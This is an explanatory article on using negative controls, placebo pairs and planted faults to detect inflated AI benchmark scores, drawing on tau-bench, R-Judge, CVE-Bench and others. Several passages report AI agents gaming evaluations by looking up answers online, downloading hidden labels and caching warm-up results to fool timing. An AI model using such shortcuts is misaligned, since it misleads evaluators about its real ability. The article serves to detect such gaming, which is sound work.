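# Negative controls for AI benchmark scores: detecting answer leakage, proxy reward, repeated attempts, unreported fallbacks and selective reporting

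## What a negative control is and what it tests in a benchmark

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring how a system handles them. People read the scores as measurements of ability, so they expect a system that solves 80% of a set of programming tasks to be good at programming. A negative control tests this interpretation with a run in which the ability cannot contribute to the score. The score should then fall to a level that the evaluator knows in advance. If it stays high, something other than the ability produced it.

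The method is much older than AI. A chemist who measures lead in drinking water also runs a sample of pure water, the blank, through the same instrument. Any lead reading in the blank must come from the glassware, the reagents or the instrument, and the same source has probably raised the readings for the real samples. Epidemiologists, who often work from medical records because they cannot run an experiment, adopted the idea, and *Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) made the term popular among them. Suppose the records show that people who had a flu vaccine die less often in winter. Broken legs can serve as a negative control outcome, an outcome that the treatment cannot affect. If vaccinated people also break fewer legs, they were probably already fitter or more careful, and that difference may explain part of the gap in deaths too.

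Besides the absence of an effect, a good control needs the same bias structure as the thing it stands in for, as Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negative controls and how to use them*. The hidden factors that could distort the main result must be able to distort the control as well. For example, frailty raises the risk of both death and broken legs, so broken legs can serve as a control for death. Frailty doesn't affect left-handedness, so a badly biased study could show no sign of the bias if left-handedness were the control. Researchers often overlook this requirement. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers, of which only 4.3% gave reasons for assuming a shared bias structure.

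In a benchmark, the same requirement means that the evaluator removes the ability and leaves in place everything else that could raise the score, including the software that runs the tasks. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) shows why the software matters. Chen ran 4,320 episodes of a benchmark in which an AI agent deals with a shop's customers and changes records in its database. To grade an episode, the benchmark's code resets the database and runs a reference solution to determine what the database should contain. It never restores the agent's version. This is harmless in the benchmark's own software, which uses the verdict from that grading and does not read the database again. Chen's software scored each episode separately after the session had ended, so it read a database containing the reference solution's changes and credited them to the agent. As a result, an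 agent that only said goodbye passed the database check.

When Chen replayed the recorded actions against a clean database, overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The agent with the highest original score, which had led by a margin too small to mean much, dropped to third of four. No agent had cheated, and a negative control run through the benchmark's own software would not have revealed that Chen's overall score was almost 29 points too high.

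A control's null expectation, the score it should fall to, is often above zero. In *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark built from interactive behavioural experiments, a script that pressed random valid keys earned a mean composite score of 31.31 across a hundred sessions, partly because the benchmark gives credit for finishing the experiment, which the script always did. A score of 35 would therefore be little evidence of an agent's ability. An earlier round had also exposed several checks that random play passed too easily, and the developers tightened, replaced or dropped them. How far a control must exceed its null expectation to count as a problem is a statistical choice to make before the run.

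A negative control helps measure how strongly a correct answer supports the claim that a system has the ability being tested. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), on false findings that generative AI produces in science, states that if a claim were false, the evidence for it should not appear. The strength of the evidence is then the chance of a correct answer with the ability divided by the chance of one without it. Suppose a question has 100 options and a system is right 90% of the time. Blind guessing succeeds 1% of the time, so the ratio is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90. Now suppose that clues in the wrong options let a control without the ability succeed 10% of the time, a rate that can only be found by running the control. The ratio drops to 9, as if the question had only ten options.

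A negative control that shows an effect is stronger evidence of bias than a null result is evidence against it. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) point out in *Negative controls* that two opposite biases can cancel and leave a null result, and that no finite sample can prove the absence of an effect.

### Baselines, ablations and positive controls

Evaluators already run several kinds of comparison that resemble negative controls. One is a baseline, which is a score to beat. *MLS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can invent better machine-learning methods, includes in each task the strongest established method that the benchmark's developers could reproduce. That method should score well, so its high score doesn't suggest a problem with the benchmark. A random guesser can serve as both a baseline and a negative control. Evaluators check whether the new system beats it and,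 for the negative control, whether the guesser itself scores higher than guessing should.

An ablation removes one part of a system to measure its contribution. If a hypothetical coding agent solves 62% of its tasks with web search and 55% without, search adds seven percentage points, but there was no expected score to check either result against. An ablation is also a negative control when it removes something so essential that the system should only be able to guess. For example, a model that takes a reading test without the passage should score about 25% if each question has four options.

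Positive controls guard against the opposite error. A positive control is a run with a known correct outcome, or with a deliberately planted fault, that the evaluation must recognise. OHDSI's *Chapter 18 Method Validity*, a handbook chapter from a network of health-data researchers, describes both positive and negative controls as research questions whose answers are already known. A benchmark needs both because a broken grader can pass either one alone. In *Anchor* (2026), a set of 300 tasks in business software, the reference solution received full reward on every task and a run without any agent received zero on every task. Without the full rewards, the zeros could also have come from a grader that rejects everything. Bots and colleagues make a similar point about epidemiology, where negative controls can be poor at detecting errors that push a result towards zero.

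Planted faults test the checks themselves. Chen put seven classes of defect into the grader, and his checks caught 54 of the 57 cases that behaved differently from a sound grader. All three misses involved the same defect, a grader that hides its own errors, once on each of three test targets. Because he wrote all the defects himself, the figure doesn't estimate how many unknown defects the checks would catch. *LeakBench* (2026), which audits agents that build clinical prediction models, has both a positive and a negative control for each of its checks. One of its control agents ranks patients fairly well and passes the check for leaked information, but fails the checks on whether its probabilities are accurate and whether acting on them would do any good. If either of those two checks passed this agent, it would be measuring little besides ranking.

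### Five faults that raise a score

*Answer leakage* occurs when a system gets information about the correct answer or the grader's checks in a way the benchmark's designers did not intend. The system can then score well whether or not it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

A *proxy reward* is a measurable stand-in for the real goal. It is a fault when the measure rises but progress toward the goal does not. If a call centre pays staff by the number of calls they close, calls will get shorter, but some callers will ring back the next day with the same problem.

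Extra attempts can also raise a score. *Retry inflation* is the part of a score that comes from undisclosed attempts, or from attempts that the other system in the comparison was not given. For example, a system might solve a task on its sixth attempt but be reported only as having solved it.

Many systems have a fallback, which is a simpler program, another model or a person that takes over when the main system fails. *Fallback erasure* is the practice of crediting the fallback's successes to the main system or leaving those cases out of the report.

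*Selective reporting* means choosing which runs, tasks, metrics or model versions to publish after seeing the results. The published results can mislead readers even if each one is accurate.

Researchers have long studied leakage, proxy rewards and selective reporting under these or similar names. "Retry inflation" and "fallback erasure" are convenient labels for practices that evaluators usually discuss without a fixed term.

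### Where the faults enter a run

A benchmark run starts with the task set, which consists of the questions and their reference answers. If the answers are public, leakage can begin before the run starts. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of AI agents on several benchmarks and found that some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, and looked up the answer there.

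The next part is the system, which for an agent is a language model plus a scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control logic around the model. Leakage can occur in the scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard their results for one customer-service scaffold because benchmark data had leaked into it, which they discovered only after paying for the runs. Fallbacks also occur in the system. The same team found that some providers swap the model behind an unchanged address without notice, and that resellers may serve differently compressed versions of a model under one name. These swaps are not strictly fallbacks, because no failure triggers them, but they also make the system that ran differ from the one named in the report.

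The harness is the software that gives tasks to the system, runs it, and collects and scores the output. Retries usually happen in the harness, because it needs some way to restart a task after a network failure, and the same mechanism can restart a task that the system got wrong. A harness can also leak answers if it leaves the grader's files where the agent can read them, and, as Chen's database shows, it can produce successes without any help from the agent.

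The grader, which software testers call the oracle, determines whether each output counts as correct. Proxy rewards arise here because a grader can only check something measurable. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a constructed test case in which a benchmark timed a program on the same inputs used in the warm-up. An agent's program stored its results during the warm-up, so the clock measured how fast it could look them up. The code was ordinary and the measured time was real, but it was no longer the algorithm's running time.

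Aggregation combines the results for single tasks into one number, which depends heavily on the counting rule. A blind guesser on four-option questions gets 25% with one attempt each. If a task counts as solved when any of four independent guesses is right, the same guesser gets 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. At this stage, someone can also quietly drop the cases that the fallback had to handle.

The last stage is reporting, where a team can omit retries and fallbacks or report results selectively. For example, a team can run a sound benchmark ten times and publish only the best result. No control inside the published run will detect this, because nothing in that run is wrong. The control has to cover how the team chooses what to publish.

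### Possible faults and used faults

A benchmark's answers can be accessible even if a particular system never uses them. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent has to work out which telecom records belong to the same customer. In one run, the agent built a matching procedure from the files it was meant to use. In another, it found the hidden labels in a public repository, downloaded them and rearranged them into the required format. Both runs received the same reward because the grader checked only the final file.

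The task has the same flaw in both cases, but only one of the scores is wrong. Zheng and colleagues therefore give one verdict when a task has an open route but there is no sign that the agent took it, and another when there is evidence that the agent tried or used it. A third verdict covers runs where the evidence is missing or contradictory. They found such exploits in 314 (69%) of the 456 runs they labelled by hand, but they had selected those runs from more than 31,000, so 69% is not the rate at which agents cheat on benchmarks.

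Shao and colleagues call a score misleading only if the protocol made a shortcut available and the shortcut earned credit. If an agent reads a hidden file but submits work that doesn't rely on it, the score is not misleading. Usually a shortcut earns credit because the agent used it, but in one benchmark an empty submission received full marks without any strategy on the agent's part. Where a fair comparison exists, they measure the damage as the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. On Frontier Science, a set of research problems, runs that closely matched the text of the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others 0.403, a gap of 0.447. Since this compares different runs, some of the gap may reflect other differences between them.

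A negative control mainly tests whether a benchmark can award credit without the ability it is meant to measure. If a run without that ability scores above its null expectation, some other route to credit exists and is enough by itself to earn points. Finding out whether the system under test took that route requires either the trace (the recorded sequence of the system's actions and outputs) or a sealed run (a rerun with the suspected routes to the answer closed and everything else unchanged). The agent's side of the trace may not be enough. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, a detector given only the agent's transcript and the final result was right 36% of the time, against 96% for one that also had the harness's own records and could abstain when the evidence was insufficient.

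The table pairs each fault with a control. Every control except the sealed run removes the ability being tested, or any real difference in that ability, while still allowing the fault to occur.

| Fault | Control | Result if all is well |
|---|---|---|
| Answer leakage | Remove the material that the ability needs, such as the passage in a reading test; then do a sealed run of the full tasks | The score without the material falls to guessing; the sealed run matches the original within the margin of error |
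| Proxy reward | Submit work that fits the metric and leaves the task undone | The grader rejects it |
| Retry inflation | Put a random guesser through the same rules for attempts and counting | The guesser scores what chance predicts for the number of attempts in the report |
| Fallback erasure | Switch off the main system and leave the fallback on | The main system gets no credit, and the record assigns every remaining success to the fallback |
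| Selective reporting | Enter identical copies of one system as rivals and apply the usual rules for choosing what to publish | No copy comes out ahead by more than the margin of error |

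## Setting up the controls before the run

An evaluator who picks a control after seeing the scores can usually find one that the system passes. So before the run, the evaluator writes the claim as one sentence, then lists the rival explanations for the score, chooses a control for each, computes each control's null expectation and sets the threshold that will count as a failure. The evaluator then freezes these decisions and starts the run.

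Suppose a developer says its coding agent fixes 60% of the bugs in a benchmark of 200. A testable version of the claim would be that, with one attempt per bug and no access to the published fixes, the agent by itself repairs 60% of these 200 bugs. Negating each part of this claim gives most of the rival explanations for the score: the agent had several attempts, it found the published fixes, another model wrote some of the patches, or the patches pass the tests without repairing the bugs. The claim should also state the number of runs, because the developer may have run the benchmark several times and reported only the best result.

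Each rival then gets a control, as in the table above. Controls are harder to set up when nobody knows the right answers, which is common with new scientific claims. For this reason, *CONFIRM* (2026), a paper on AI agents that analyse brain scans, presents NeuroClaimBench, a benchmark that includes 150 claims with deliberate flaws in their methods. An agent should withhold a claim that rests on a flawed method, whether or not the claim is true, so the correct verdict is known in advance.

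### Null expectations and thresholds

Some null expectations can be calculated. A model that answers 200 four-option reading questions without the passages should get about 50 right, but the threshold has to allow for luck. Pure guessing produces 61 or more correct answers less than 5% of the time, so an evaluator who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm can set the threshold at 61.

Other null expectations follow from how the control is built. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured how much certain mistakes in data handling inflate the scores of prediction models. To test one of these mistakes, Sharma added a random category, unrelated to the outcome, to each dataset. Its true contribution was zero, so any systematic gain had to come from the mistake. The average gain was 2.4 percentage points of AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases and is 50% at chance.

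Where neither method works, the evaluator has to measure the null expectation, as *CogArena* did with random key presses. A calculated null expectation can also be wrong. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which studies how narrow training can make a language model misbehave more widely, simulated its main statistics before running any model, once with no effect and once with a planted one. Adding up the effects of separate training domains turned out to give a bad null expectation, because it would have shown an effect of combining them where there was none. The study used a measured one instead.

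Thresholds also have to account for the number of controls. If five independent controls each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. Testing each at 1% brings that chance below 5%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers a slightly less strict correction called Holm's procedure and applies it to every comparison, including any the user would rather leave out.

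### Checking that a control can fail

If the evaluator blocks the coding agent's internet access for a sealed run but the block doesn't work, the sealed score will match the open score, just as it would on a benchmark without leaks. A control is only useful if it can detect the fault, which the evaluator can check by planting one. For example, the evaluator could give the agent the published fixes for 40 bugs in a trial of the open run and leave them out of the sealed run. If the agent normally fails about half of its bugs, it should pass about 20 more in the open run. If the comparison shows no gap, it would also have missed a real leak of that size.

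The evaluator should plant the fault under the same settings as the real run. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a model on medical advice, 75% of it subtly harmful, and tested whether it had become more self-interested than the same model trained only on correct advice. When the model reasoned before answering, its rate of acceptable answers was 1.2 points lower than the comparison model's, which is within the noise. With reasoning switched off, it was 30 points lower. An evaluator who had tested only with reasoning on would have reported no change despite the planted fault.

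A planted fault of known size can also show whether an evaluation measures the fault's size correctly. In Kaplan's earlier study, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), two shortened versions of a model had lost 0.59 and 1.05 rating points in previous tests, and Kaplan registered these figures as predictions for the new run. The new run detected both losses and ranked them correctly, but they were about twice as large as predicted. The evaluation was sensitive enough to detect the faults, but the old figures did not hold for new material and different settings.

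### How many control runs

When the null expectation is zero, the control fails if even one run passes. Zero passes are more reassuring when there are more runs. If the true pass rate is *p*, the chance of no passes in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Zero passes in 20 runs gives an upper bound of about 14%, and zero in 200 gives about 1.5%. Dividing 3 by *n* gives nearly the same bounds.

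Small sets of control runs often miss rare faults. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of empty submissions, 20 runs will reveal the fault only 18% of the time, while 200 runs will reveal it 87% of the time. These percentages assume that the runs are independent. If the fault affects only certain tasks, 200 runs made up of ten repeats on each of 20 tasks may give little more information than 20 runs.

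A control with a higher null expectation needs even more runs, because chance successes make small faults harder to detect. Suppose clues in the wording let a model score 30% on the reading test above without the passages. With 200 questions and a threshold of 61, the control would detect this slightly less than half the time.

### Comparing an open run with a sealed run

Suppose the invented coding agent passes 120 of the 200 bugs in the open run and 104 in the sealed run, a difference of 8 percentage points. If the evaluator treats the runs as separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference is about −2 to 18 points, which includes zero. But both runs used the same bugs, and some bugs are hard in both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing such results question by question, which cancels out this shared difficulty.

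In this example, 98 bugs pass in both runs, 22 pass only in the open run and 6 pass only in the sealed run. The standard error of the difference depends on the last two numbers:

√(22 + 6 − (22 − 6)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from about 2.9 to 13.1 points. The exact McNemar test uses only the 28 bugs whose results differed between the runs. If sealing made no difference, each of these bugs would be equally likely to pass in either run, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 6 would have a probability of about 0.004.

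The same standard error determines how small a leak the design can detect. Kaplan defines the minimum detectable change as the smallest change that a test detects 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. Here that is about 7 points, so the test would usually miss a leak that raised the score by 4 points. Halving the minimum detectable change takes four times as many tasks, or 800 bugs.

A sealed run that shows no significant drop doesn't prove that the scores match. If the 28 bugs had split evenly, the difference would be zero, but the 90% interval would still run from −4.4 to 4.4 points. If the evaluator had decided in advance that a difference of up to 3 points is harmless, that result would be inconclusive. Kaplan's earlier study applies this rule to ratings and declares two versions equivalent only when the whole 90% interval lies within 0.3 points of zero. In the coding example,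 an evaluator would need about 420 bugs to show a match within 3 points, even if the observed difference were zero.

### Tasks that come in clusters

These calculations assume that the tasks are independent, but benchmark tasks often come in groups. For instance, the 200 bugs could come from 40 code repositories, with five bugs each. If an agent can find the fix for one bug in a repository's public history, it can probably find the fixes for the other four there. The 28 bugs with different results would then count as fewer than 28 independent pieces of evidence.

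If the open-minus-sealed differences within a repository have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7. The 95% interval then runs from −0.8 to 16.8 points. Because this interval includes zero, the 8-point drop could be due to chance, and the McNemar p-value of 0.004 is no longer valid.

Evaluators rarely know this correlation in advance, but they can account for it using the data. Miller gives a clustered standard error for paired differences:

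SE = √(Σ_c (Σ_i (d_ic − d̄))²) / n

Here d_ic is the difference on task *i* in cluster *c*, d̄ is the average difference and *n* is the number of tasks. Differences that point the same way within a cluster add up before squaring, which makes the error larger. How much larger varies widely by benchmark. For single scores, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

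The alternative is to treat each cluster as one observation. Sharma had 120 paired runs for each mistake, from eight datasets, three kinds of model and five ways of splitting the data. Because runs on the same dataset are not separate replications, Sharma averaged them and calculated the statistics from the eight averages. The 95% interval around the 2.4-point gain was therefore wide, from 0.6 to 4.9.

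Repeating the same tasks only partly makes up for having few of them. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, split the variance of an average pass rate into a part from the agent's varying results on the same task, which shrinks with more attempts, and a part from differences between tasks, which shrinks only with more tasks. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty, a second attempt at every question cuts the variance by a third, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. This limit applies to claims about bugs in general. If the evaluator only wants to know whether the score on these 200 bugs is too high, more attempts can make the estimate as precise as needed.

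### Placebo pairs

A placebo pair is two clean runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, so any difference between their results is noise. For the coding agent, the evaluator would do the open run twice. If 13 bugs had different results in the two runs, 7 one way and 6 the other, the split of 22 to 6 after sealing would stand out. If the two open runs also split 22 to 6, the evaluator could not attribute the split after sealing to a leak.

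In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) used placebo pairs in a study of how much various mistakes inflate a model's AUC across 2,047 datasets. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, gave identical results with every seed. The AUC of random forests, which combine many partly random decision trees, typically varied by 0.0027 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in 10.4% of random-forest comparisons a new seed reversed which algorithm looked better. Roth therefore treats any effect below 0.003 as possible noise. Most data-preparation mistakes had effects below this level, while choosing the best of ten model configurations by their test scores added 0.040.

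Two of Roth's other controls showed effects where none were expected. In 92 datasets of currency prices, an efficient market should leave no pattern over time for a model to exploit, so ignoring the order of events should have had no effect. The effect averaged −0.006, twice the noise level, although Roth treats it as confirmation of the method. The second result is more troubling. When the "best" configuration comes from a pool of one, there is nothing to select, so the effect should be zero, but it was −0.021. Roth attributes this to noise, but noise should average out over about 2,000 datasets, and this result is roughly 25 standard errors from zero. The two procedures probably differed in something besides the selection, and the same difference may have distorted the figure of 0.040.

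A single placebo pair gives only a rough idea of the noise. Kaplan tested 40 model versions twice each. On the self-interest test, the 95% interval for the difference between the two runs excluded zero for two of the 40, about as many as chance alone should produce, so the intervals had roughly the right width. But when Kaplan ran the same unmodified model on different servers, its results varied by up to 3 points. If the open and sealed runs will take place on different servers or days, the placebo pair should too.

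### Freezing the plan

The evaluator now freezes the claim, controls, thresholds, sample sizes, prompts, harness and analysis code. A common method is to publish a hash of each file before the run. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that written plans of this kind, already central to research on human subjects, should become standard for behavioural experiments with AI agents, and offers a template.

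Software can enforce the freeze. In *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark in which agents plan a year of experiments, the run would not start unless the hashes of all 167 locked files matched. The lock did not cover the preregistration documents, whose hashes the team recorded only after the run, from a version it had uploaded beforehand.

The plan should include numerical criteria for interpreting each possible result. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), a study of AI systems that have to act quickly, defined failure, partial success and strong success by where the confidence limits would fall. The study also ran every analysis script on positive and negative controls before using it on the results.

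If a run departs from its plan, the report should show both the plan and the change. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), the main run used a different agent and a different outcome measure from those in the frozen plan. Under the plan's rule, the researchers could not count it as a test of their hypothesis, so they reported it as a null result and later did the run they had specified. Freezing predictions also makes wrong ones hard to hide. Roth recorded 13 predictions before collecting the data, and two failed. He still calls the study exploratory because he did not register the predictions with anyone else.

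### The Discovery Certification Protocol

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these steps in the Discovery Certification Protocol, a procedure for auditing AI research agents that run experiments, read the measurements and submit a result. The protocol tests whether an agent without the experiments could have scored as well.

After checking that the result beats a baseline, the auditors run a negative control. They give fresh agents the same model, budget and starting information as the first agent, but not its history or any new measurements. If any fresh agent reaches the target score, within a small tolerance, the claim fails. If none does, the upper bound on their success rate must still be at most 5% at 99% confidence, which requires at least 90 attempts. The main audits used 96, for a bound of 4.7%.

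This control can fail, as it did in a trial audit on a packing problem, where a fresh agent beat the original result. In two audits with real data, Yacht and Ionosphere, none of the 96 agents reached the target. However, the accompanying positive controls were weak because the agents only had to copy a marker from a file and finish. This shows that they could read and write files, but not that they could have solved the problem.

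An optional last stage tests the effect of the measurements directly, with 30 target pairs and 60 null pairs per audit. In a target pair, two fresh agents continue from the same point. One receives true measurements from its experiments, and the other receives a neutral message with no measurements. In a null pair, the starting information already determines the answer, and the two agents receive different uninformative messages. Success rates should be the same for both messages, and if they differ, the wording of a message may be affecting the results.

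Ning and colleagues registered a threshold for each kind of pair. For the target pairs, the lower end of the 99% interval had to exceed a minimum useful effect plus a safety margin. For the null pairs, the whole interval had to lie within that margin of zero. The table gives differences in success rate, in percentage points.

| Audit | Successes with true and neutral feedback | Interval for target pairs | Lower end required | Interval for null pairs | Margin allowed | Verdict on feedback |
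|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database tuning | 30/30 and 0/30 | 64 to 100 | 51 | −9.5 to 9.5 | ±17 | Pass |
| Simulated catalyst | 30/30 and 0/30 | 64 to 100 | 51 | −9.5 to 9.5 | ±17 | Pass |
| Yacht | 9/30 and 0/30 | −8 to 57 | 30 | Incomplete: 59 of 60 pairs usable | ±10 | Inconclusive |
| Ionosphere | 16/30 and 0/30 | 9 to 78 | 30 | −9.5 to 12.9 | ±10 | Inconclusive |

The sample sizes left little room for error. With 30 target pairs and a required lower end of 51 points for the interval, true feedback had to win at least 28 pairs even if it lost none. With 20 pairs, winning every one would not have been enough. The real-data audits also had too few null pairs to allow any disagreement. Perfect agreement in 60 pairs gives an interval of ±9.5 points, and the margin was ±10, so the single disagreement in Ionosphere pushed the interval outside the margin. About 80 null pairs would have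 allowed one disagreement.

The passes apply only to one model with a particular budget and set of starting information, and the null pairs do not establish how the neutral message affects the target task. Ning and colleagues collected and checked the records themselves. They call the verdicts local decisions and issued no formal certificate, which would require an independent authority.

Some verdicts also changed after the runs. The database audit was inconclusive on feedback until the team corrected the code that checked one of its registered rules, so only the catalyst audit kept its original pass at this stage. In another audit, on images of dried beans, one agent created an extra file, which made the record incomplete under the original rules. The team relaxed the rule after the fresh agents' results were scored, and the audit then passed. Ning and colleagues report that pass as exploratory,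 alongside the original verdict.

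## Checking that the grader fails agents that do no work

The Discovery Certification Protocol uses at least 90 fresh agents for a single negative control. An agent that makes no attempt at the task is a much simpler control, usually requiring only a few lines of code and no language model. It should come first, because a grader that passes such an agent may also be giving real agents credit for work they haven't done.

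The standard set has four agents, each suited to a different weakness in the grader.

| Control agent | Likely fault if it passes |
|---|---|
| Returns nothing | The grader treats an empty reply or an unchanged environment as success |
| Gives a constant or random answer | The answers are easy to guess, or the metric rewards one-sided answers |
| Claims success without acting | The grader relies on the agent's own report instead of checking the result |
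| Outputs everything it can find | The grader looks for the right answer and ignores the wrong ones around it |

The evaluator should run these agents on every task, because the faults often affect only some tasks and a sample can miss them. If the agent and the grader always behave the same way, one pass through the full set gives the control's exact score. When a language model does the grading, its verdicts can vary, so the evaluator needs several passes.

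### Returning nothing and returning everything

The best-known benchmark to fail this control is tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Chen also used. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that stopped immediately without doing anything passed 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. By comparison, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks.

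The do-nothing agent passed some tasks because they are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer might ask for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the ticket and refuse. The grader compares the final database with the correct one and, on some tasks, also checks the agent's replies for certain text. The impossible tasks require neither a database change nor specific text, so an agent passes whether it correctly refuses or does nothing. An evaluator could have predicted the 38% pass rate without running anything, by counting the tasks with neither requirement.

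The GPT-4o agent scored 35%, although 38% of the tasks only required it to leave the database alone. It must therefore have failed some of those tasks by making a change that it should have refused. Reporting the impossible tasks separately would be more informative than subtracting 38 points from every score, which would also remove credit that agents earned by refusing for the right reason. A stricter grader could require the agent to look up the ticket and explain the refusal.

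Zhu and colleagues also tried a spamming agent, which put the whole database into its reply. It scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks. It passed more tasks than the do-nothing agent because some tasks required a string from the database, and the grader only checked whether the reply contained it. On the 50 airline tasks, the gain was just one task. Both agents do the same thing on every attempt, so requiring an agent to pass a task several times in a row wouldn't have lowered their scores.

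WebArena, which tests agents on copies of websites, had a similar flaw. In tasks where the right answer was "N/A", the grading language model accepted an empty reply, and a do-nothing agent could pass 4.4% of the tasks. That share is small, but it could still matter when two agents' scores are only a few points apart.

These results come from a wider review in which Zhu and colleagues examined 17 benchmarks and developed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The checklist covers whether a task can be solved only with the intended ability, whether the grader's verdict matches real success, and how developers report results. They applied it to ten benchmarks and found that seven had tasks that could be solved without the intended ability, and seven had graders whose verdicts could differ from real success. The checklist also asks developers to report scores for trivial agents. Only the developers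 of GAIA, a test of general assistants, did so, by including results for a search engine.

### Which of these flaws have been repaired

Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack web applications with known weaknesses. The grader counted one kind of database attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the database never executed it. This flaw inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. Another check was meant to detect the attacked application contacting a forbidden server, but agents could pass it by contacting the server themselves. The team became suspicious when agents kept passing this check in trial runs, and blocking agents' direct access to the server lowered success rates by 10%. Overall, the repairs cut the overestimate by 33 percentage points.

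No fix for tau-bench's impossible tasks appears to have been published. The version in Chen's 2026 study still graded agents on the final database and the required text, so an agent that did nothing could probably still pass those tasks. Its successor, tau2-bench, compares databases on some tasks and runs task-specific checks on others. Users of either benchmark can check their own copy by running the do-nothing agent.

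### Constant and random answers

When a benchmark asks for a label, giving the same answer every time can outscore real models. In R-Judge, the model under test labels 571 records of AI agents at work as safe or unsafe. The main metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of records labelled unsafe that really are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model finds). Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that always answering "unsafe" earns an F1 of 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models they tested.

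The score follows from the share of unsafe records, π. A constant "unsafe" finds every unsafe record, so its recall is 1, and its precision is π:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe (π = 0.527), so always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 score of 0.690. If 90% were unsafe, the same constant answer would score 0.95. A coin toss has the same precision but half the recall, so it scores about 0.51 on R-Judge. An evaluator who tested only a random guesser would therefore set the expected score for an agent that does no work far too low. When the answers are labels, the safest approach is to score each possible constant answer and use the highest result as the baseline.

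The five models that scored below the constant answer had F1 scores between 0.30 and 0.57, although all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Their scores were low because they missed unsafe records, and recognising safe ones does little to raise F1. OpenAI's o3-mini labelled 97% of the safe records correctly and scored 0.702, barely above the constant answer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, labelled only 4% of the safe records correctly, so it was close to answering "unsafe" every time. Its F1, calculated from its published rates, is about 0.70, roughly the same as o3-mini's.

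Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, clearly separates the two models. o3-mini scores 0.76 and Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.52, while a model that gives the same answer for every record would score exactly 0.5.

### Claims without actions

The third control agent does nothing and reports that it has finished. Chen used a stricter version that also gives the exact text the grader looks for but never makes the required database changes, so a grader that checks only the text will pass it.

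A benchmark can pass this control and still have a related weakness. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, examined MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated patient records. When an agent asks to change a record, the software replies that it has executed the request successfully, but no code makes the change. The benchmark's developers described this simplification in their paper, but the agent is not told about it. The grader then takes the success message as evidence. The score therefore measures whether the agent sent the right request, not whether the record would have changed.

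An agent that only claimed success would probably fail MedAgentBench, because the grader also requires a request with the right contents. To test whether a grader passes agents that change nothing, an evaluator can take a competent agent and block its tools from changing any records, while the tools still return their usual replies. The agent's score on tasks that require a change should fall to zero, but on MedAgentBench it would stay the same, because the grader checks the request and not whether the record changed.

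### Testing the checks with planted faults

Chen used a set of eight checks, which can run without a language model, to find tau-bench's unrestored database. Three are controls with known answers, and the other five are invariants, which are properties that a sound grader has on every task. The last column shows how many detections of his planted faults depended on only one check.

| Type | Requirement | Detections by this check alone |
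|---|---|---|
| Control | An agent that does nothing, or gives the required text without the required changes, fails | 15 |
| Control | The reference solution passes | 0 |
| Control | An accepted alternative spelling of a required answer passes | 5 |
| Invariant | Grading leaves the database unchanged | 0 |
| Invariant | Grading an episode twice gives the same verdict and leaves the same database | 0 |
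| Invariant | The order of grading has no effect on the verdicts | 9 |
| Invariant | After an error, the grader restores the database and reports the error | 6 |
| Invariant | After a session, the database stays as the agent left it, with no added actions | 0 |

The do-nothing control was the most valuable by this measure, but a check that scores zero can still be useful. When Chen put the original database fault back, the last invariant detected it on every task he sampled, although other checks also caught it.

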